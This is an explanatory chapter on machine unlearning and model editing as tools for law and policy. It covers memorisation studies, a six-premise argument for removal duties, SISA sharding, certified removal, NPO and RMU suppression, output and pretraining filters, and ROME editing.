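# Machine unlearning and model editing as a basis for law and policy

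## What a trained model holds, and why people want parts of it removed

Machine unlearning is any method meant to make a trained AI model lose the effect of chosen training data or the ability to produce chosen content. Model editing is a narrower technique that makes a small change to a model, intended to alter one fact or association. Lawyers, policymakers and engineers are all interested in both. A person may ask a company to delete their data, a novelist may object to a model that can recite a book, and a government may not want a public model to help someone build a biological weapon. In each case, the obvious request is to remove the data, the book or the dangerous knowledge from the model. Whether anyone can do that depends on what a model contains.

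### From text to weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights (also called parameters), and a fixed recipe for computing with them. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

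P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Training sets the model's weights. The training software feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. No step saves a copy of the text, and a developer could delete the entire training set afterwards without changing how the model runs. Each document remains only as the small shifts it caused, mixed with the shifts from every other document. Each shift also depended on the ones before it, so a developer can't simply subtract one document's share at the end.

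A hospital's database keeps a patient's phone number in one row and one column. A clerk can find the row, delete it and run the query again to confirm that the number has gone. A model has no such row, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers cannot pick out what one training example contributed to the weights and delete that alone.

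Experiments on how models recall facts support the contrast. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of two open models to see when each fact became available in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all the formats drew on one store, a fact that the model could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format the model had already mastered. In about half of the testable cases it was not (47.9% for the smaller model, 50.3% for the larger). The paper also looked for small groups of components that a fact depended on in only one format. In one model, on questions about countries' official languages, switching off such a group cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same facts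 in other formats by at most 8%. An operation aimed at the open question may therefore leave the multiple-choice answer intact.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) traced how two models complete sentences like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Recall typically needed several layers (successive stages of the computation), often with gaps between them. For most facts, the researchers also found at least one backup set of layers that could do the same job.

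Some recent work suggests that the inside of a model may be more orderly than the contrast with a database implies. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in early layers that act as access points to one named entity across aliases, misspellings and languages, though the effect was clear in only one of seven models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as the special tools researchers had built because they thought neurons were too muddled to read. Still, finding where a computation picks up an entity falls well short of finding everything the weights encode about it.

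### Memorisation and generalisation

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from generalisation. It illustrates the difference with a training document that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that later outputs those digits may have stored the string, or it may have learned to multiply. The paper defines memorisation as the information a model holds about its particular training data, and measures it in bits. The more the model helps to compress a text, beyond what general knowledge of such texts would allow, the more of that text it has memorised. Under this definition, a model's ability to output a text is not enough to show that it has memorised it. Generalisation is what the model has learned from patterns across many documents, and it can produce outputs that no document contained. Below,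 unless another sense is given, memorisation has a simpler meaning, which is a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training data exactly or almost exactly.

Morris and colleagues measured how many bits a model can memorise by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to replace specifics with reusable patterns. One recent model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the figure holds at that size, the model can store roughly 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens of training text, which is enough to hold at most a small fraction of that text word for word.

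The share memorised varies widely between books, however. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Such probabilities are normally tiny. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance gets all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts. They counted a probability above one in 1,000 as successful extraction. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Yet about 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages that the same model would complete at least once in 100 attempts, and prompting it with the book's first few words was enough to extract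 a near-perfect copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta, the share stayed below 0.4% in every model.

A match between a model's output and its training text does not by itself prove memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that one has to compare the probability of the training text with that of similar text the model never saw. On Wikipedia articles, one model reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, because short stretches of prose are predictable. The comparison also detects memorisation that no user would notice. For books, the probability threshold for counting a 50-token passage as memorised fell as low as 10⁻²⁷, which is far too low for anyone to obtain the passage by prompting but still higher than the probability the model gave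 to comparable unseen text. This meaning of "memorised" is broader than the ability to reproduce a text because it includes traces in the weights that ordinary use will never reveal, and the difference could matter in court.

### Who has the weights

Many commercial models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send prompts to it. The company can add other software around the model, such as a filter that blocks chosen content before the user sees it, and can switch to a new version at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. As Bogen and colleagues note, such a model cannot enforce system-level safeguards on its own, so each developer who builds on it would have to add them. The publisher also cannot recall copies that people have already made.

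People can extract memorized text from a model even when its weights are private. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that a model offered as a company's service also reproduced two whole in-copyright novels almost word for word.

### Three things someone might want out

Three examples recur in the chapters that follow, and they differ in ways that matter.

One is a private person's phone number, a short, exact string that appeared on a few web pages before the model was trained. Giving this number a far higher probability after the person's name than other numbers of the same form is good evidence that the model memorised it. But a model can also produce the right digits without having seen them, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

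Another example is a novel. It is long, its text is fixed, and researchers can measure whether a given model has memorised it. But its traces in the training data extend well beyond the book file, to quotations, reviews, study guides and fan sites.

The last is virology knowledge that would help someone make a dangerous virus. It may not come from any single document. Bogen and colleagues give a parallel from chemistry, where a student could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school curriculum. Safety researchers are largely worried about this kind of generalisation here. Much of the same knowledge also helps people who develop vaccines.

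### How unlearning became a policy idea

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* described systems that could drop a piece of data along with everything computed from it, and then run as if the data had never existed. They had three motives. The first was privacy, and they cited the 171,183 links that Google had removed by October 2014 after the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten". The second was security, since attackers can plant false examples in the data used to train a malware detector. The third was annoyance. A colleague had lent a laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the colleague's phone kept showing news about the show even after the search record was gone.

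"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" proposed two tests, completeness (how thoroughly the system forgets) and timeliness (how fast). Its method met both by rewriting the learning algorithm so that the model depended on the data only through a few sums. If S = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ), where g is a simple transformation of each data point, then forgetting x₂ means subtracting g(x₂) from S and recomputing the model from the new total. For one detector of malicious JavaScript, this took under a second, while retraining took more than a day. The method suits algorithms that can be written as sums, but language models are trained through a long series of updates that each depend on earlier ones, which can't be reduced to a few totals in this way.

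The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gave machine unlearning a legal purpose. It includes a right to erasure, which machine-learning researchers commonly take to cover trained models as well as stored data, though Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as still open to debate. Destroying a model because one person among thousands had objected seemed excessive, so researchers looked for ways to remove one person's influence and keep the rest.

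Generative AI then widened the aim of unlearning. A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has two possible outputs, but a chatbot can produce almost anything, so people began to want control over a model's outputs as well as its training data. Copyright lawsuits and privacy enforcement added pressure. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, mention a €15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which OpenAI later got set aside. Safety was another reason for interest in unlearning. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024 and quoted by Bogen and colleagues, suggested that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones useful for making bioweapons. "Unlearning" had come to cover requests that the 2015 method never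 addressed, and Xu and colleagues point out that a request may now concern a fact or a skill whose source documents nobody can identify.

### The argument behind a duty to remove

A law, court order or safety rule that requires removal on demand takes a good deal for granted. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The model holds the item in a sense that matters to the law or to safety.
2. The item can be delimited.
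3. An operation takes the item out and does not merely hide it.
4. The item stays out when someone modifies the model.
5. An outsider can check.
6. The cost, the delay and the damage to the rest of the model are acceptable.

Conclusion: a duty to remove on demand can be met.

The premises must all be true of the same item in the same model. A method that works on a small classifier, or a check that works only for novels, does not show that the conclusion holds for virology.

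Premise 1 establishes that there is something for the duty to apply to. If a model produces a phone number only by stringing together plausible digits, the person whose number it is can complain about the output, but the model contains nothing in particular to delete. The words "in a sense that matters" are needed because what matters differs between bodies of law. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues observe that a copy inside the weights may matter under copyright law even if there is no practical way to extract it. A safety agency would presumably care much less about text that nobody can obtain.

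Without premise 2, nobody could say what counts as compliance. Engineers need a forget set, the data whose effect they must remove, and usually a retain set, the data whose effect they must keep. Bogen and colleagues show how easily the boundary between the two becomes unclear. If someone asks for their photographs to be removed, it is unclear whether that includes family pictures or a stranger's snapshot with the person in the background. Removing "Spiderman" raises the same question about children in Halloween costumes.

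Premise 3 rests on the difference between removal and suppression. Removal means making the weights what they would have been had the chosen data never been used in training. Suppression means making the content less likely to appear in outputs, whether or not the weights still encode it. Suppression can happen without removal, even when nobody intends it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on a series of new facts. Later facts displaced earlier ones, and the model failed every test question about some of them. Where the training had consisted of repeated statements, those lost facts still kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability, which measures how likely a sentence stating the fact is under the model. A duty to remove depends on this premise, but a law that only required the phone number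 to stop appearing would not, because suppression could satisfy it.

Weights also change after the operation, because companies keep training their models and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it further. This is the reason for premise 4. Its importance depends on the item. If a determined expert can recover a phone number, the harm may be slight, but one person who restores the virology knowledge and reposts the model undoes the removal for everybody.

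Premise 5 makes the duty enforceable. The company that performs the operation has an interest in reporting success, and a claimant who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot readily tell whether the company altered the model or only added a filter. If a court could not tell either, it would have to take the company's word.

Premise 6 is needed because engineers can already remove the influence of data they can identify, by discarding the model and training a new one without that data. Bogen and colleagues call this often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. It is also hard to fit within deadlines like California's, which gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. Removal can also damage the model, since one stripped of virology may be less useful for medicine. How much expense, delay and damage is acceptable will vary with the stakes.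 A government might think a full retraining well worth it to keep a weapons capability out of circulation, but nobody would order one for each of several thousand phone numbers.

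## How unlearning methods remove or suppress information

Retraining a model without the data to be removed is usually too expensive to do on request, but it is the standard that any cheaper removal method has to meet. Some methods meet it for simple models and for models whose developers planned for data deletion. Most methods for large language models are designed only to suppress information.

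### A definition of removal

Let D be the full training set, and let F, the forget set, be the part of D whose influence must be removed. D \ F is everything in D except F. Train(D) is the model trained on D, and Unlearn(Train(D), F) is that model after the unlearning operation.

Training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data give different weights. It would make no sense to require that an unlearned model match one particular retrained model. The comparison has to be between distributions, meaning how probable each possible model is under each procedure. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define successful unlearning as follows:

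Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(D \ F).

Assurance that exact unlearning has occurred has to come from the procedure that produced the weights. Comparing two sets of weights cannot establish it, because training on the same data can produce different weights, and different datasets could in principle produce the same ones.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relax the definition so that the two distributions need only be close. Written for a whole forget set, their condition is that for every set T of possible models,

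P(Unlearn(Train(D), F) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(D \ F) ∈ T) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. P means probability, ∈ means "is in", and e is the constant 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

For example, T could be the set of models that give a certain person's phone number a probability above one in 1,000 after the person's name. If 1% of training runs without F would produce such a model by accident, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, which Guo and colleagues use in several experiments, unlearning may produce one at most 2.7% of the time. With ε = 5, the limit is 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. A claim of "certified" removal therefore means little until the company states its epsilon.

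Guo and colleagues show that it isn't enough for the weights to end up close to those of a retrained model. They use a simple model in which each training example has its own weight, which is zero if the example was absent. An operation could shrink one of these weights almost to zero, making the new model numerically very close to a retrained one. But anyone who saw that the weight wasn't quite zero would know that the example had been in the training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept any stated measure of distance, between weights or between behaviours, as long as the comparison is with a model retrained without F.

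### Retraining and sharded training

Retraining from scratch on D \ F satisfies the exact definition by construction. Researchers often call it the "gold standard", but Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because retraining only deals with data that somebody has found and listed.

Bourtoule and colleagues cut the cost by arranging the original training so that each example reaches only a small part of the system. They call the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

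1. The developer splits the training data at random into shards, say 20, and puts each example in one shard only.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange updates.
3. Within a shard, training takes in the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, the system runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.
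5. To delete an example, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the copy saved before its slice, and trains that one model again from there without the example.

One deletion thus means retraining one model on about 5% of the data, or less with slices. The advantage fades as deletions accumulate. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 19/20 and escapes K of them with probability (19/20)^K, so the expected number of shards that K deletions touch is

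20 × (1 − (19/20)^K).

With 20 shards, ten deletions affect about 8 shards, twenty affect about 13, and sixty affect about 19. Processing all sixty in one batch therefore takes about 95% of the work of a full retraining. Processing them one at a time takes 60 × 5%, or the work of three full retrainings. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the gains over full retraining disappear above roughly three requests per shard.

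They expected real demand to stay below that, because deletion requests seemed to run at around one per million data points. This rate is less reassuring for a language model, because the saving depends on the number of deletions per shard, not their share of the data. In a corpus of a billion web pages, one in a million is a thousand deletions, enough to affect all 20 shards. One request can also require many deletions. If a person's phone number appears on 60 pages scattered at random, removing it would affect about 19 shards, and removing a much-quoted novel would affect all 20.

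More shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data. On simple tasks, such as reading house numbers in photographs, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from the house-number photographs, with accuracy less than two points lower. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 points. In another test, starting from a model already trained on public images closed most of a similar gap, but the deletion guarantee then covers only the data added afterwards.

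*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds only for deletion requests that do not depend on the published models. This matters for privacy because someone may request deletion in response to a model's output, such as when a chatbot recites their phone number. Covering such requests requires a modified scheme in which the developer draws each shard independently.

A developer cannot convert an existing large language model to sharded training. SISA works because each example influenced only one of 20 separate models, whereas every document helped shape the single set of weights in a model such as Llama 3 405B (Bogen and colleagues' example). To use SISA, the developer would have to train 20 new models, which amounts to retraining from scratch, and then run all 20 for every query. Restarting from a copy of the weights saved during training doesn't help much either.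 If training passes through the data once in random order, the earliest of 60 documents to be removed will on average appear less than 2% of the way through, so the developer would have to redo more than 98% of the run. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, conclude that SISA-style methods are rarely practical for modern language models.

### Certified removal without retraining

For some models it is possible to calculate what retraining would have done. Guo and colleagues work with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. The loss, the measure of error that training minimises, has a single lowest point for these models. When an example drops out, that point moves, and one step of Newton's method estimates where it goes:

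w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

Here w* stands for the trained weights and w⁻ for the weights after removal. Δ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss, which measures how strongly and in which direction the example pulled on the weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the remaining examples curves. Multiplying Δ by the inverse of H, written H⁻¹, gives the change to make to the weights.

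The Newton step usually misses the new lowest point of the loss by a little, and this error can reveal something about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to mask the error. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) covers a variant that masks the error by adding noise after the Newton step instead. In Guo and colleagues' version, each removal uses up part of an error budget, and the developer retrains the model when the budget runs out.

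Where the method applies, it is much faster than retraining. For a classifier of scenes in photographs, one removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. Adding enough noise to support over 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual examples were harder to remove than typical ones. In a test on handwritten digits, misshapen 3s and 8s had affected the weights most. This is a problem for privacy because the people with most reason to ask for deletion may often be unusual.

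The scene classifier was a thin layer on top of a large network trained on a billion public Instagram images, and the removals applied only to that layer. A language model's memorised text is stored in the large network, where the method doesn't work. The loss of such a network has no single lowest point, and Guo and colleagues state that their guarantee does not extend to this case. The Hessian would also need a row and a column for every weight, or 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the computation intractable for large language models.

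The theory is still advancing for simpler models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that when a model has many parameters, removing data with a single Newton step requires so much masking noise that the noise corrupts parts of the model that should stay intact, while two steps require far less. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) proved that their method is as accurate as any can be when the developer has only the trained model, the forget set and a small sample of the remaining data. The proof covers models trained on squared error. The method aims to correct the bias from bad data, so the result need not be independent of those data.

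A developer can also use differential privacy to limit every example's influence from the start. Guo and colleagues note that such a model already satisfies their definition without a removal step. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as unlearning, because the influence is small but never zero. The loss of accuracy may matter more in practice than this disagreement. With a strict limit (ε of about 0.1), a fully private network read house numbers correctly only 22.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for a private network topped with a linear layer that supports data removal.

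### Suppression by further training

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished model and train it a little more. Xu and colleagues write the usual objective as a weighted sum

λ_f × L_f + λ_r × L_r + γ × Ω,

which the training software makes as small as it can. L_f is a forget loss that falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, L_r is a retain loss that falls as it gets better on other data, and Ω is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. The λs and γ set how much each part counts. The methods differ mainly in their choice of L_f.

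**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. Write P_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a text y, such as a phone number, after a prompt x, such as "Her number is". Training made log P_θ(y | x) larger, and gradient ascent makes it smaller by minimising

L_GA = average over F of log P_θ(y | x).

Gradient ascent is meant to undo training by reversing the direction of the weight updates, which makes the text to be forgotten less probable. The loss it minimizes has no lowest value. Cutting a probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand, so the software can keep changing the weights indefinitely. The model soon produces gibberish on every subject, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

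The TOFU benchmark contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictitious and the added training is short, it takes little computation to train a comparison model without the ones to be forgotten. A statistical test then checks whether the two models rate true and false answers alike, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. On the 1% task, gradient ascent scored best at its sixth update and then deteriorated sharply. The best point to stop varied with no clear pattern.

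**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. It compares the current probability with P₀(y | x), the probability in the original model, and minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (P_θ(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β).

This loss cannot fall below zero. Each update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio P_θ / P₀. Both r and the multiplier start at 1, and the multiplier shrinks as r falls. The constant β controls how quickly it shrinks, and as β approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. With β = 1, once the phone number has become a hundred times less likely, the multiplier is about 0.02, so that example barely changes the model any further.

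NPO combined with a retain loss was the only method tested that achieved meaningful forgetting on the 10% task while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With tuned loss weights, it could also forget 50% and 90% of the authors. Forgetting was measured by comparison with a model that never saw the data, which is better evidence than a model's failure to answer. But the test looks at only one statistic, and two models it can't tell apart may still differ. The model had also learned the forget set recently, in a short burst of training, whereas a web page is learned among trillions of other tokens. After NPO, the model answered questions about forgotten authors fluently but wrongly. If it did the same when asked for a real person's phone number, it could give out someone else's.

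**RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) targets hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge of virology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released it together with a test of such knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. One version of the paper calls the method CUT and describes a benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost over $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous information and cover closely related knowledge, such as techniques for reconstructing viruses. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not prove it could help one.

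RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out, the software draws a random direction u once, and then trains on two kinds of text. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards c × u, a fixed and meaningless point. When it reads ordinary text, training holds the activations where they were in the original model. The loss is

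L_RMU = average over F of ‖z_θ(x) − c × u‖² + α × average over R of ‖z_θ(x) − z₀(x)‖².

z_θ(x) is the activations of the model being trained on text x, z₀(x) is the original model's activations on the same text, and R is the ordinary text. The notation ‖ ‖² means squared distance, c sets how far to push the activations, and α balances the two aims.

Li and colleagues report a large drop on WMDP with most general ability intact. But the loss does not refer to what a model trained without virology papers would do. Such a model could presumably still make some sense of a virology paper placed in its prompt, whereas RMU trains a model to lose track of such text. RMU is therefore a fairly blunt form of suppression. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises it for disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry, even though the same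 activations often serve harmless knowledge too. The choice of direction can also have side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness, and the models then unlearned the hazardous material and also scored higher on a test of truthful answers. Another direction might have an unwelcome side effect.

### Filters after training and before it

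An output filter screens the model's finished answer for forbidden content without changing the weights. It may look for an exact string or use a second AI model as a classifier. An input filter screens prompts in the same way. Developers can also add standing instructions to avoid a subject, though Bogen and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise.

A filter for a phone number is easy to write but harder to make complete, since a user can ask for the digits in words or in reverse order. To block the number, the company also has to keep a record of it, so it still holds personal data about someone who asked to be forgotten. The same applies to characters and books. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter against Spider-Man must be able to recognise Spider-Man.

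Pretraining data filtering means leaving chosen material out of the training set before a model is first trained. A model trained on D \ F meets the exact definition without any further operation. Filtering is also technically easier than any later method, because engineers can search a training set and delete from it, unlike a model. For example, a developer could remove everything that looks like a private phone number before anyone complained. But filtering cannot be used to meet a request that arrives after training, and Li and colleagues point out that users may put hazardous knowledge back through further training.

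### Five mismatches, tried on a phone number

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what people want from them. Removing a phone number is probably the easiest of the usual requests, so it is a fair test of how serious each mismatch is.

*Suppressing an output is not a substitute for removing the data.* This applies fully to the phone number, because the weights may still encode the digits after NPO or when a filter blocks the output. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training recovered supposedly forgotten material. If a law requires the company to stop using the person's data, blocking the answer doesn't comply.

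*Removing data does not guarantee that the output disappears.* A model retrained without someone's phone number could still produce the full number by chance, but this is very unlikely. If it gets the area code right and picks the other seven digits at random, it will produce a particular American number once in ten million attempts, and no user could tell that this one was correct. A more realistic worry is that the company missed a page containing the number. Output that survives data removal is a much more serious problem for characters. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, but it could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because it had learned from people's personal photographs.

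*A model's outputs can include information that its weights lack.* Researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model. If a user pastes in a web page that lists the number, or the chatbot looks it up online, the answer can contain the number even after it has been completely removed from the weights. Xu and colleagues add that an AI system may hold the same information in search indexes, caches and stored memories of earlier conversations, which do not change when the weights do. The presence or absence of the number in an answer therefore does not prove whether removal worked.

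The same model output can have both legitimate and harmful uses, and no change to the weights can block only the harmful ones. For example, a plumber's customers and a stalker may both ask for the plumber's phone number. This limitation does little to weaken the case for deletion, because a person who asks for it normally wants the number gone for everyone. It matters more for virology, where a vaccine developer and an attacker may need the same answer.

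*Unlearning can remove more than intended.* Deleting the pages that list a phone number also deletes everything else on them, and training a model not to recite that number may make it worse at reciting others, such as a clinic's emergency line. Engineers can check whether it has by testing the model on a sample of other numbers. Before running a similar test for virology, they would have to decide which related knowledge the model should keep.

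### What the word should cover

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for requests that name a definite set of training data and for methods that aim to match retraining without it. They would call filters, refusals, NPO and RMU something else, such as suppression or obfuscation. They argue that using the term loosely has distorted research. Studies commonly measure success by how little a model's answers overlap with the reference answers. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on this measure, even though a retrained model would often get part of the answer right. The TOFU benchmark included a retrained model for comparison, but several later studies that use TOFU left out that comparison.

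In their most telling hypothetical, a company trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematics solutions generated by a rival's model and must later make its model unlearn them. If the only test is whether the model still reproduces those solutions, the company can pass by blocking that output and keep the improved mathematical ability. Under the strict definition, the model would also have to lose any ability that a model trained without the solutions would lack.

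There are also reasonable arguments for the wider usage. The strict definition excludes requests to remove a fact or skill that can't be traced to identifiable source documents. Many people who make such requests are harmed only when the model reveals the information, so they only need it to stop appearing in answers. Strict unlearning can fail to achieve this, because a model retrained without one web page may learn the same information from another. A company that cannot afford to retrain its largest model also has no retrained version to compare the unlearned model with.

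Yoon and colleagues concede most of these points but reply that they call for different names and different tests. In law their view seems stronger, because a judge who reads that a company has "unlearned" a novel will naturally assume the model no longer contains it. But the broad sense is already common in benchmarks and safety reports, and Yoon and colleagues call it a reasonable compromise to keep the umbrella term, as long as each use carries a qualifier tied to a definite guarantee. "Removal" and "suppression" can serve as those qualifiers.

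### Cost, delay and damage

Whether the cost, delay and damage to the rest of the model are acceptable (premise 6) depends heavily on which operation a law requires.

A law that requires removing information from a large language model already in use is impractical for ordinary requests, because the only known way to do it is to retrain the model. Collecting requests spreads the cost, and a company that is about to train a new model anyway could leave out every listed page with little work beyond finding them. Omitting a few thousand pages from a corpus of billions would do little harm to the model. But a person with a right to deletion within 45 days would have to wait for the next model, and the old one might stay in use after that.

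Suppression takes far less computation than a full training run. Zhang and colleagues ran all their TOFU experiments on two graphics processors, and a filter needs no training at all. RMU must process both hazardous and ordinary text, which *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes as a drawback, but this is still very little computation by comparison. Damage to the model's other abilities is harder to judge, because researchers mostly measure it with broad tests, and a model can keep its overall score while getting worse at something the test hardly covers. For the phone number, premise 6 very probably holds if suppression is enough. But premise 3 rules out suppression, so a duty to remove information from large models already in use has difficulty satisfying both premises.

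The stakes in virology could justify fully retraining a model, but the loss of useful abilities is a harder problem. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning inherently reduces what a model can do and may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved researchers the original model, which is feasible only while its developer controls access to the weights. A government that wanted such knowledge removed rather than suppressed would do best to say so before training starts, when the developer would only have to filter the data and accept the lost ability.

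## Model editing as a way to change a single fact

Unlearning starts from data whose effect somebody wants undone, whereas model editing starts from a statement that somebody wants changed. For example, a chatbot might name Volvo as the employer of an engineer who works for Ericsson. To edit the model, the developer only has to specify the new answer, not find the web pages behind the error. This avoids much of the difficulty of delimiting an item (premise 2). But editing doesn't aim to produce the model that would have resulted from training without those pages, which might contain no information about where she works. Xu and colleagues therefore accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old association.

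Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, which here are the engineer, "works for" and Volvo. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object.

### How ROME rewrites an association

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), partly to test an idea about how models store facts. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module processes each token's activations separately. To find out which parts matter for recalling a fact, the researchers used causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times:

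1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The software records all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the software puts back the recorded activations at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information about the fact.

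Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, assigned to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at a single middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward modules accounted for most of this recovery, so ROME edits one of them.

A feed-forward module contains two matrices, or tables of weights. ROME treats the second one, W, as a store of keys and values. The first matrix helps turn the activations for a name into a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying by W gives another list, the value Wk, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. An edit then takes three steps:

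1. The software computes the key k* for the engineer by averaging the keys that her name produces after 50 short random openings.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model complete "works for" with "Ericsson". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes a sentence like "She is a", so that the edit does not alter the rest of its picture of her.
3. It replaces W with a new matrix W′:

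W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use and ᵀ turns columns into rows. Nobody can list those keys, so the researchers estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and Λ is a column that points from the old value, Wk*, towards the new one. Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. This change disturbs the existing pairs less, measured by total squared error, than any other change that would store the new pair.

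Multiplying a column by a row gives a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how someone with access to the weights can use this pattern to identify the edited layer. This helps somewhat with premise 5, but a claimant who can only send prompts could not do it.

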